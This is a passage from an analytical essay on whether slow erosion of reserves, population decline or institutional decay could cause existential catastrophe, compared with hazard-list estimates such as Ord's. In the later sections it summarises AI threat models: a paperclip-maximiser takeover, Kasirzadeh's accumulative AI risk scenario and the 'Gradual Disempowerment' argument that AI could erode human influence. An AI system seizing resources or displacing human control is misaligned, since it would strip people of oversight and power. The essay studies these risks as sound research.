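Farming could face the same problem on a much larger scale. Few farmers in industrial countries still know how to plough with animals. Moersdorf and colleagues (2023) estimated that losing fertiliser, irrigation, machinery and pesticides would cut world crop yields by about 35% to 50%. A drop that large could starve billions of people, but 80 million survivors would need only about 1% of the food the world eats now. Losing farming techniques is therefore a stronger reason to expect mass death than to expect that humanity would never recover.

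Fuel is a more lasting difficulty. Early industry used coal dug from near the surface, and much of that coal is gone. MacAskill considers this a serious obstacle to a second industrial revolution and a further reason to stop burning coal. Lewis Dartnell's essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015) examines charcoal, water power and other substitutes, and concludes that industrialising without coal would be very difficult but perhaps possible. Brazil already makes some of its iron and steel with charcoal. Survivors could also salvage refined metal from ruined cities, so they would have to smelt less than their ancestors did.

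These studies may be too optimistic about a collapse that follows long erosion. Survivors of a sudden pandemic would find full warehouses, working machines and recently used manuals, whereas after a century of neglect the warehouses might be empty and the machines worn out. But erosion might also leave billions of people alive, with far more skills between them than 80 million survivors would have. Nobody has studied which of these differences would matter more.

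#### Recovery with worse values

In his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield considers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule them out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. If those systems were much worse than today's and became impossible to change, humanity could recover its technology and still suffer a flawed realisation.

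MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable. If so, a society that industrialised again after a collapse might keep slavery. But values that depend on historical accident could also turn out better the second time. Even bad values would cause an existential catastrophe only if later generations could never change them, which doesn't follow from collapse alone.

### A limit on ideas

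The economist Charles Jones describes how progress could stop without a collapse. In his model, living standards depend on the total number of ideas people have discovered, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A shrinking population discovers fewer new ideas each year.

In the simplest version, the stock of ideas, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to the population, *N*:

growth rate of *A* = αN

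where α is a constant. If the population shrinks at a rate η, the growth rate of ideas shrinks at the same rate. Let g₀ be its value today. Adding up all the growth until year *t* gives

ln(A_t ÷ A₀) = (g₀ ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

The second bracket approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the stock of ideas can never exceed

A* = A₀ × e^(g₀/η)

If the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year today and the population shrinks by 1% a year, the stock approaches a limit of *e* (about 2.7) times its current size. People never stop discovering things, but each year's growth rate is about 0.99 times the previous year's, so total future growth is finite.

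A more realistic version allows for ideas becoming harder to find:

growth rate of *A* = αN^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ describes how much extra people add to research, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Studies of several industries suggest that β is about 3 if λ is 1. Doubling the stock of ideas then cuts its growth rate to an eighth if the number of people stays the same. The table uses these values and assumes that income rises in proportion to the stock of ideas.

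| Year | Population compared with today | Income if ideas stay equally hard to find | Income if ideas become harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 14% | 2.37 | 1.53 |
| 300 | 5% | 2.59 | 1.57 |
| Limit | 0% | 2.72 | 1.59 |

With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, income levels off at about 1.9 times today's. At these rates, income closes half the gap to its limit in 49 to 97 years, depending on the version. Jones gives longer times, between 85 and about 250 years, but for a population shrinking by 0.5% a year.

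Income reaches a limit because the population shrinks, not because it is small. If the population stayed constant, income would grow without limit in both versions, though more and more slowly if ideas became harder to find.

If people also forgot ideas, living standards would eventually fall. In the simplest version of the model, if people lost 0.2% of their knowledge a year, income would peak at about 1.6 times today's level after 160 years and return to today's level after about 500.

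This route supports the possibility of permanent stagnation but not the rest of the erosion argument, because it does not require a trigger, a threshold or a hidden loss of reserves. It does involve a form of hysteresis, because Jones finds that if a society waits too long before encouraging larger families, even the best policy in the model may let the population dwindle. By then, the ideas that additional people would produce no longer justify the time spent raising those people. But the society's members could still choose to have more children, so whether the decline continues depends on what they value.

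#### Will the population keep shrinking?

The United Nations projects that the world's population will peak in the 2080s and then decline, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. Geruso and Spears find that where women's average number of lifetime births has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Policies to encourage births can raise yearly birth rates, but mainly by changing when people have children, with little effect on how many they have.

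But a few decades of low fertility are weak evidence about the next thousand years. Jones mentions that high-fertility groups could eventually reverse the decline, and cites Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose women had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If such groups made up 0.1% of humanity and grew by 2% a year while everyone else shrank by 1%, world population would fall to about a fifth of today's level over roughly 200 years and then grow again. The recovery would depend on their descendants continuing to have large families, and many groups' birth rates have fallen as they became richer.

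#### Does a smaller population slow progress?

The data so far seem to contradict Jones. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) finds that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, with no loss of total output. It compares countries' birth rates with their growth 20 years later, using data from 1950 to 2020, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* One possible explanation is that a shortage of workers encourages firms to develop labour-saving technology.

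But this comparison can't settle the question, because a country with few births can use ideas from everywhere else, so its own growth need not suffer. The model concerns the number of people looking for ideas worldwide, and world population more than tripled between 1950 and 2020. A shortage of new ideas could appear only once the worldwide number of researchers fell, and even then a larger share of people could become researchers. A tenfold rise in that share would offset a 1% yearly population decline for about 230 years.

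#### Research by machines

Jones acknowledged in 2022 that AI might keep living standards rising while the population shrank. In *Chad Jones* (2025), the San Francisco Fed's transcript of a talk, he describes giving an AI model a problem in economic theory that usually took him an hour or two. The model produced the right answer in five minutes. He thought billions of virtual research assistants were possible in the future.

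If machines could do research without people, the growth rate of ideas in the simplest equation would become α(N + M), where *M* is the machines' contribution measured in human researchers. Even if *M* stayed constant at a tenth of today's human effort, growth would settle at 0.1% a year instead of zero, and income would have no upper limit.

The limit returns if some research tasks always need a person. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such tasks "weak links". Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors per user as they did in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

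In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), infinitely productive machines in 95% of tasks multiply output by only about 3.6 if the amount of human work on the remaining 5% stays the same. If everyone moved into those tasks, the same formula would give a factor of about 72. Applied to research in the version where ideas become harder to find, the smaller factor would raise the eventual limit on income from 1.6 times today's level to about 2.3 times, and the larger factor would raise it to about 6 times. Output would still depend on the number of people, so a shrinking population would lead to a plateau.

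If machines can eventually take over nearly every task, the outcome depends on how strongly new ideas and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ. When Φ is below 1,

long-run growth rate = Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)

where *n* is the rate of population growth, so steady growth requires a growing population. When Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even with a constant population. They estimate Φ at 0.95 if AI continues the historical pattern of American business, and at 2.06 if the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry. They regard these as two extremes. Both simulations assume that the population grows by 1% a year, so they don't show directly what would happen if it shrank.

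AI is therefore the most serious objection to the idea that population decline could lead to permanent stagnation. The model predicts a plateau only if the decline continues for centuries and there is at least one essential research task that machines never learn to do.

### Three hundred years of decline

If the world lost 0.5% of its productive capacity every year for 300 years, with no war, pandemic or sudden collapse, it would keep about 22% (0.995³⁰⁰) of what it had. If the population stayed constant and output fell in proportion to capacity, average income would drop to roughly its 1950 level. Many people would live shorter and harder lives than people do today, but few would say that humanity in 1950 had lost its potential.

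Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what could happen after year 300. If capacity then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its starting level in about 150 years. The total delay of about 450 years would be terrible for the people who lived through it but small compared with the hundreds of thousands of years humanity might still have. If capacity instead stayed at 22% until humanity died out, the 300-year decline would have been the start of permanent stagnation. People alive in year 300 could not tell from production figures which of these would happen.

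The decisive moment might also come long before year 300. Suppose the last people who know how to restart some vital industry die in year 180, when capacity is at 41%, and nobody ever relearns how. On Bostrom's definition, humanity loses its potential that year, although output falls by the usual 0.5%.

A harder case is one in which people could recover but never want to. If each generation is content at 22% and chooses not to rebuild, humanity's potential seems intact, because the next generation could still choose differently. But if no generation ever does, the future turns out exactly as it would have if recovery had been impossible. This is not a catastrophe if only lost ability counts, but it may be one if the standard is what humanity actually achieves.

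People also disagree about how much achievement is enough. In slides for Jones and Kortum's (2022) session on *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Sam Kortum wrote that he was not sure he cared if the last million people on Earth were "only 2.7 times richer than us". The population would fall to one million in about 900 years if it declined by 1% a year. Bostrom would count their world as permanent stagnation if humanity never reached technological maturity, however comfortable they were.

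Slow decline causes a further problem for definitions that refer to a single event. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of the future. If that value fell by 0.5% a year for 300 years, 78% of it would disappear, but no single year's loss would be large enough to count. The definition could cover a period instead, but someone would then have to choose how large the total loss must be. The decline would not reach a cut-off of 90% within the 300 years. It would pass a cut-off of 50% in year 139, which would look much like the years before and after it.

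## Comparison with models built on acute shocks

Most published estimates of existential risk begin with a list of hazards. The estimator gives each hazard a probability of causing an existential catastrophe within some period, then combines the probabilities into a total. An acute-shock model like this has no obvious place for a decline that makes every hazard on the list more dangerous. But it produces numbers that people can dispute, which none of the four versions of the erosion argument has done.

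### Two ways to put numbers on hazards

The best-known list is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his personal estimates for the following hundred years. They appear here only to show the method.

| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
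| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology and dystopian governments | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures add up to 19%. If the hazards are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, slightly less than the sum, as with Manheim's components. Ord's own rounded total was 1 in 6.

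The evidence behind the rows varies greatly. For natural hazards, Ord relied on humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. No such record exists for AI. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity within the century at 50%, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20%. Both figures are judgements, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10.

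Ord cautioned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, considers even that range surprisingly narrow and suggests that order-of-magnitude uncertainty may be appropriate. It also points out that Ord's book does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 for AI includes the "slow slide" it mentions, in which people hand more and more power to AI systems. Some other rows also cover gradual risks. "Other environmental damage", for example, includes overpopulation, resource depletion and the loss of species. The table has no row for neglected infrastructure or failing institutions.

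In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median specialist saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster's figures were 9% and 1%. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, so a decline that killed more people over fifty years might not have counted.

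Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The wording of questions can also greatly affect the estimates. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Specialists are probably less sensitive to wording, but an effect this large is a reason to be cautious about any small probability that people produce on request.

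### Risk factors

Ord did not think that a list of hazards was enough. He also described "risk factors", which make existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one directly. To measure a risk factor, we ask how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared:

contribution of a factor = total risk − total risk without the factor

Ord guessed that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut existential risk over the century by about a tenth. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so the reduction would be about 1 in 60, more than a hundred times his estimate for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards. He therefore thought that people who work for peace between the United States and China might be reducing existential risk at least as much as people who track asteroids. He called the opposite of a risk factor a "security factor" and suggested better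 education as a possible example.

The contributions of different factors can overlap. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 1% and happens only if there is a war and governments are too weak to contain it. Preventing the war would remove the whole 1%, and so would strengthening the governments. Adding the two contributions would give 2%, twice the actual risk.

Erosion is a risk factor in Ord's sense, and estimators can easily count it twice. Ord's total of 1 in 6 is meant to include the effect of any likely decline in institutions, so someone who adds a few percentage points for "institutional decay" counts part of the risk again. Estimators can just as easily leave erosion out. A forecaster who assumes today's hospitals when estimating the danger from pandemics ignores any decline in hospitals over the next eighty years.

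A reader cannot tell from the final number which mistake the forecaster made. In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have been pessimists in general, or they may have thought that society copes badly with disasters, in which case their estimates already included some vulnerability.

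Ord is sceptical of stories in which two disasters combine. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. He considers a case in which climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of being extreme, and extreme climate change makes another risk ten times as large. On average, this raises the other risk by 45%. That adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the risk from a natural pandemic (1 in 10,000), but 1.5 percentage points to the risk from an engineered pandemic (1 in 30). A risk factor therefore matters mainly through its effect on the largest risks.

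This objection has less force against erosion than against double disasters. Erosion is a continuing condition, and where it is already happening, its probability is close to 1, so the combined scenario needs only one unlikely event. Ord similarly suggested that even moderate warming might strain governments enough to raise the largest risks by a tenth. His rough guess for climate change as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%.

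### One formula for both views

A simple formula can include both shocks and erosion:

yearly risk = frequency of shocks × probability that a shock exceeds R

Here *R* is the society's tolerance, the size of the largest shock it can absorb. Erosion lowers *R*, whereas work on particular hazards tries to reduce the frequency or size of shocks.

Suppose there is one shock a decade on average, so the frequency is 0.1 a year. Suppose also that the probability of a shock being larger than *s* is

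P(size > s) = s^(−2) for s of at least 1

and that *R* starts at 10. One shock in a hundred is then too large to absorb, and the risk in the first year is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. All these inputs are invented. The risk over a century is 1 minus the chance of getting through all hundred years.

| Change in tolerance | R in year 100 | Risk in year 1 | Risk in year 100 | Risk over the century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
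| Rises 1% a year | 27 | 0.10% | 0.01% | 4% |
| Constant | 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| Falls 0.2% a year | 8.2 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 12% |
| Falls 1% a year | 3.7 | 0.10% | 0.73% | 27% |

The risk in the first year is the same in all four cases, so an analyst who measured it perfectly and assumed it would stay constant would predict a 9.5% risk for the century in each. That prediction would be less than half the true risk in the last case and more than double the true risk in the first.

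The example also shows how much contributions can overlap. When *R* falls by 1% a year, stopping the fall would lower the century's risk from 27% to 9.5%, so erosion contributes about 18 percentage points on Ord's measure. Stopping all shocks would lower the risk to zero, so shocks contribute all 27 percentage points.

In the same case, cutting the frequency of shocks by a tenth lowers the risk only from 27% to 25%. A government would have to prevent more than two-thirds of all shocks to lower the risk as much as halting the fall in *R* would.

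This ranking of policies depends on the invented inputs. Suppose a government could either halve the frequency of shocks or halt the fall in *R*. Halting the fall gives a risk of 9.5%. Halving the frequency gives a risk of 15% if *R* is falling by 1% a year, but only 6% if *R* is falling by 0.2% a year.

The effect of erosion also depends on the mix of large and small shocks. Changing the exponent from −2 to −1 makes enormous shocks more common relative to moderate ones. If we also raise the starting value of *R* to keep the first-year risk at 0.1%, a 1% yearly fall in *R* produces a risk of 16% over the century instead of 27%. With an exponent of −3 and a starting *R* lowered to keep the same first-year risk, it produces 47%. Erosion matters most if many shocks are only slightly too small to cause a catastrophe today. Nobody knows the right exponent for shocks to civilisation as a whole.

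#### What the formula leaves out

If the frequency of shocks is zero, the formula gives a risk of zero, however low the society's tolerance. It therefore cannot represent a society that fails without a trigger. To include this possibility, we could add a second term:

yearly risk = frequency × P(size > R) + g(R)

where g(R) is the chance that a society with tolerance *R* fails in a year without any shock. The strong conclusion of the erosion argument needs this term if no outside event is necessary, as in permanent stagnation caused by a shrinking population. Nobody has estimated it.

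The formula also treats shocks and erosion as separate, although a shock can cause erosion. A war may kill engineers and use up savings, leaving the survivors less able to withstand the next war. Suppose a shock arrives exactly once a decade, and each one the society survives lowers *R* by 10%. The risk over a century is again 27%. But preventing one of the ten shocks lowers the risk to 22%, compared with 25% when erosion had a separate cause, because the society also avoids the damage to its reserves.

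Shocks can also lead people to rebuild reserves, as when central banks began to rely more on stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis. The effect may therefore be positive for some shocks and negative for others.

Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own framework, which describes risk as a hazard that occurs with some probability. They say it can work poorly for hazards that move slowly, interact or trigger one another. They still defend the language of risk because it lets researchers speak clearly about the worst outcomes. They also suggest speaking of a single "global catastrophic risk" with many contributors instead of a list of separate "risks", which would at least discourage people from treating the contributors as independent.

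### The same distinction in the debate about AI

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws the same distinction for AI, separating "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In the standard example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips takes control of the world's resources to make more. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

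Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. AI systems have filled the media with convincing fakes, connected devices are easy to hack, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, distrust prevents governments from coordinating a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

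The scenario fits the weak conclusion better than the strong one. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a very large shock even to a healthy society, so the scenario mainly shows how erosion could make a great disaster worse. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. That supports premise 4, the worldwide spread of failure, but not premise 5. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, but most of the services it disrupted resumed.

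A second objection is that accumulating harms are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations, but concedes that researchers still need new methods to calculate how small risks combine. The claim that accumulative risk is no less plausible than decisive risk therefore has no quantitative support yet.

The two routes may require different policies. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system.

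#### Why accidents may not be enough of a warning

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies the distinction in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who set out several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one of them, technical limits stop AI from becoming capable enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh objects that this would not remove accumulative risk, because less capable systems could still weaken society if people used them everywhere without proper safeguards.

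In another survival story, a serious accident persuades the public to support a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh thinks this is less likely to work for accumulative risk, and compares such risk to that in banking before 2008. Banks held smaller and smaller cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules. By the time borrowing could no longer contain the trouble, the whole system was fragile. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing a system's resilience before it fails, as central banks do when they calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

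The precautionary principle, which advises against policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm, may not help with risks that accumulate across many small decisions. Suppose a thousand decisions to use AI each carry an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Each one looks acceptable, but together they carry a risk of 9.5%. Vredenburgh points out that the principle does not specify whether to judge such decisions one at a time or as a group. The same difficulty arises when a government approves many small cuts to maintenance.

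#### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that needs no trigger. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. A government that relies on income tax needs productive citizens, and one that gives an unpopular order needs soldiers willing to carry it out. If AI systems replaced the workers and the soldiers, the government would lose much of its reason to care what people want.

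Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that did so might fall behind militarily. As people came to expect automation, they would have less reason to train for the threatened jobs, which would make human workers even easier to replace. All this could happen even if no AI system plotted against anyone and each did what its user asked.

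In this account, human participation matters partly because people can withdraw it. On an ordinary day nobody needs soldiers to refuse an order or workers to strike, but people under a bad government may depend on soldiers and workers being able to do so. Ordinary output could also hide the loss of this ability, as premise 2 requires. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which the economy booms and people may grow richer while their influence shrinks. In the more extreme "absolute" version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these resources more profitably.

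Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state trying to correct a harmful economy could shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

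Norway is a counterexample to the strongest reading of that comparison. It was already an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from, especially if people prepare for it. But Norway's government still relies on workers to pay taxes and run the country, so the case does not show what would happen if it no longer needed them for either.

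Another objection is that people with reliable AI advisers could notice their loss of influence and use those advisers to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because each firm and state would still gain by automating before its rivals. Whether it would be enough depends on whether countries could agree on limits and enforce them. The paper describes incentives that exist today, but its prediction that they will lead to permanent disempowerment is a conjecture.

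Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that make the conjecture easier to test. These include the share of economic output that goes to AI systems, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, since citizens cannot easily influence laws they do not understand. If AI did most economic work for decades while voters could still change government policy as easily as before, that would seriously weaken the argument.

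Arnscheidt and colleagues cite both papers as examples of how the global system could amplify developments in AI into a catastrophe before anyone builds a system with general human-level intelligence. This account fits Kasirzadeh's scenario, which has a triggering attack, better than it fits gradual disempowerment, which has no separate event to amplify. The formula has the same limitation, because Kasirzadeh's route lowers *R*, while gradual disempowerment belongs almost entirely in g(R).

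### Evidence and testability

Acute-shock models of natural hazards start from observed frequencies, because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and geologists can date past eruptions. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics and AI, which account for most of Ord's total risk estimate. Researchers who study erosion have good data on falling reserves in some places, such as English hospitals, but they have no example of such a fall leading to a global catastrophe.

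Forecasts about a whole century are also almost impossible to check. If Ord gives a hazard a 1 in 30 chance and it does not happen, the estimate may have been right, ten times too high or much too low. The 2022 tournament included questions with earlier deadlines partly so that researchers could judge whose long-range estimates deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so researchers could not use it to tell which group was right.

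Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a poor record on a technology that dominates the estimates of total risk, though faster progress does not by itself show how dangerous the technology is.

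Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. This is mildly encouraging for the study of erosion. If a country's maintenance backlog or staff shortage also changes slowly, analysts may be able to predict it several years ahead without special insight, and could then check the prediction within one career.

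But to turn a predicted staff shortage into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would also have to know how far tolerance had fallen and which shocks were coming. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe this as deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the full range of outcomes or how likely each is. An estimate of the existential risk from erosion would therefore be no more testable than Ord's figure for AI.

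### Where to spend money

Ord compares uses of money by considering how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. A problem is tractable if extra effort makes real progress, and neglected if few people already work on it. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of how much good an extra dollar would do.

#### The case for working on particular hazards

Work on particular hazards often has a clear goal. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour. Engineers could compare the result with their predictions. It is much harder to tell whether a programme to improve government has made a country more resilient, so a programme that achieves nothing may continue for years.

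Particular hazards can also be neglected. According to Wiblin and colleagues, the office supporting the international treaty against biological weapons had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. An extra million dollars would have made a large difference to that office but almost none to a national road budget.

Ord himself worried that the idea of risk factors could divert people from such work. Almost anything worthwhile, from schools to clean government, might reduce existential risk a little. People who already care about schools could then decide they are working on existential risk, without checking whether the effect is large or whether another worker would add much. The same warning applies to erosion, which can be used to justify nearly any public spending.

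But a measurable target is not always an important one. Ord estimated that asteroids pose far less existential risk than most other hazards, and no known deflection method would work on an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction. Progress against engineered pandemics is harder to measure, but by his estimates it could reduce total existential risk much more.

#### The case for general resilience

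Nobody can design a targeted defence against a danger they haven't foreseen, but a reserve can still help. In Ord's table, unforeseen dangers and "other" dangers from human activity together make up more than a quarter of the summed risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, may be among the best responses to these two categories.

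A single reserve can also protect against several known hazards. Food stocks would help after a volcanic winter, a nuclear war or a trade collapse, and spare hospital staff would help in a natural or engineered pandemic. A government that has prepared for several hazards at once has less reason to regret its choices if the probabilities in the table are wrong by a factor of ten.

General resilience has limits, though, because in the formula a shock far above any achievable *R* causes a catastrophe whatever the reserves. Food stocks, for example, might do nothing against a hostile superintelligence. On Ord's figures, halving the risk from AI alone would lower the total risk by about 5 percentage points, slightly more than halving all the other risks in the table combined. Competent regulators might reduce the risk from AI, so the condition of institutions still matters, but stocks of spare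 parts and grain probably would not help.

Arnscheidt and colleagues propose that governments set up central offices responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. They also warn that any body created to manage a complex system becomes part of it and may make matters worse. An office that required every hospital and utility to follow one emergency plan, for example, could remove the variety that would let some of them cope if the plan failed.

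#### Measuring before choosing

Kuhlemann complains that slow dangers are neglected, and Ord warns that general work is crowded. Both points are reasonable because they concern different kinds of work. Governments already spend heavily on hospitals, roads and schools, but far fewer people study how much stress these systems could withstand, and almost nobody is responsible for reserves that the whole world shares.

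The invented example can show how much such studies might reduce the risk. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that *R* is falling by 1% or by 0.2% a year, and it can either halve the frequency of shocks or halt the fall, but not both. If it halts the fall, the risk over the century is 9.5% in both cases. If it halves the frequency of shocks, the average risk is 10.3%. If it first finds out how fast *R* is falling and then chooses the better policy, the average risk is 7.7%.
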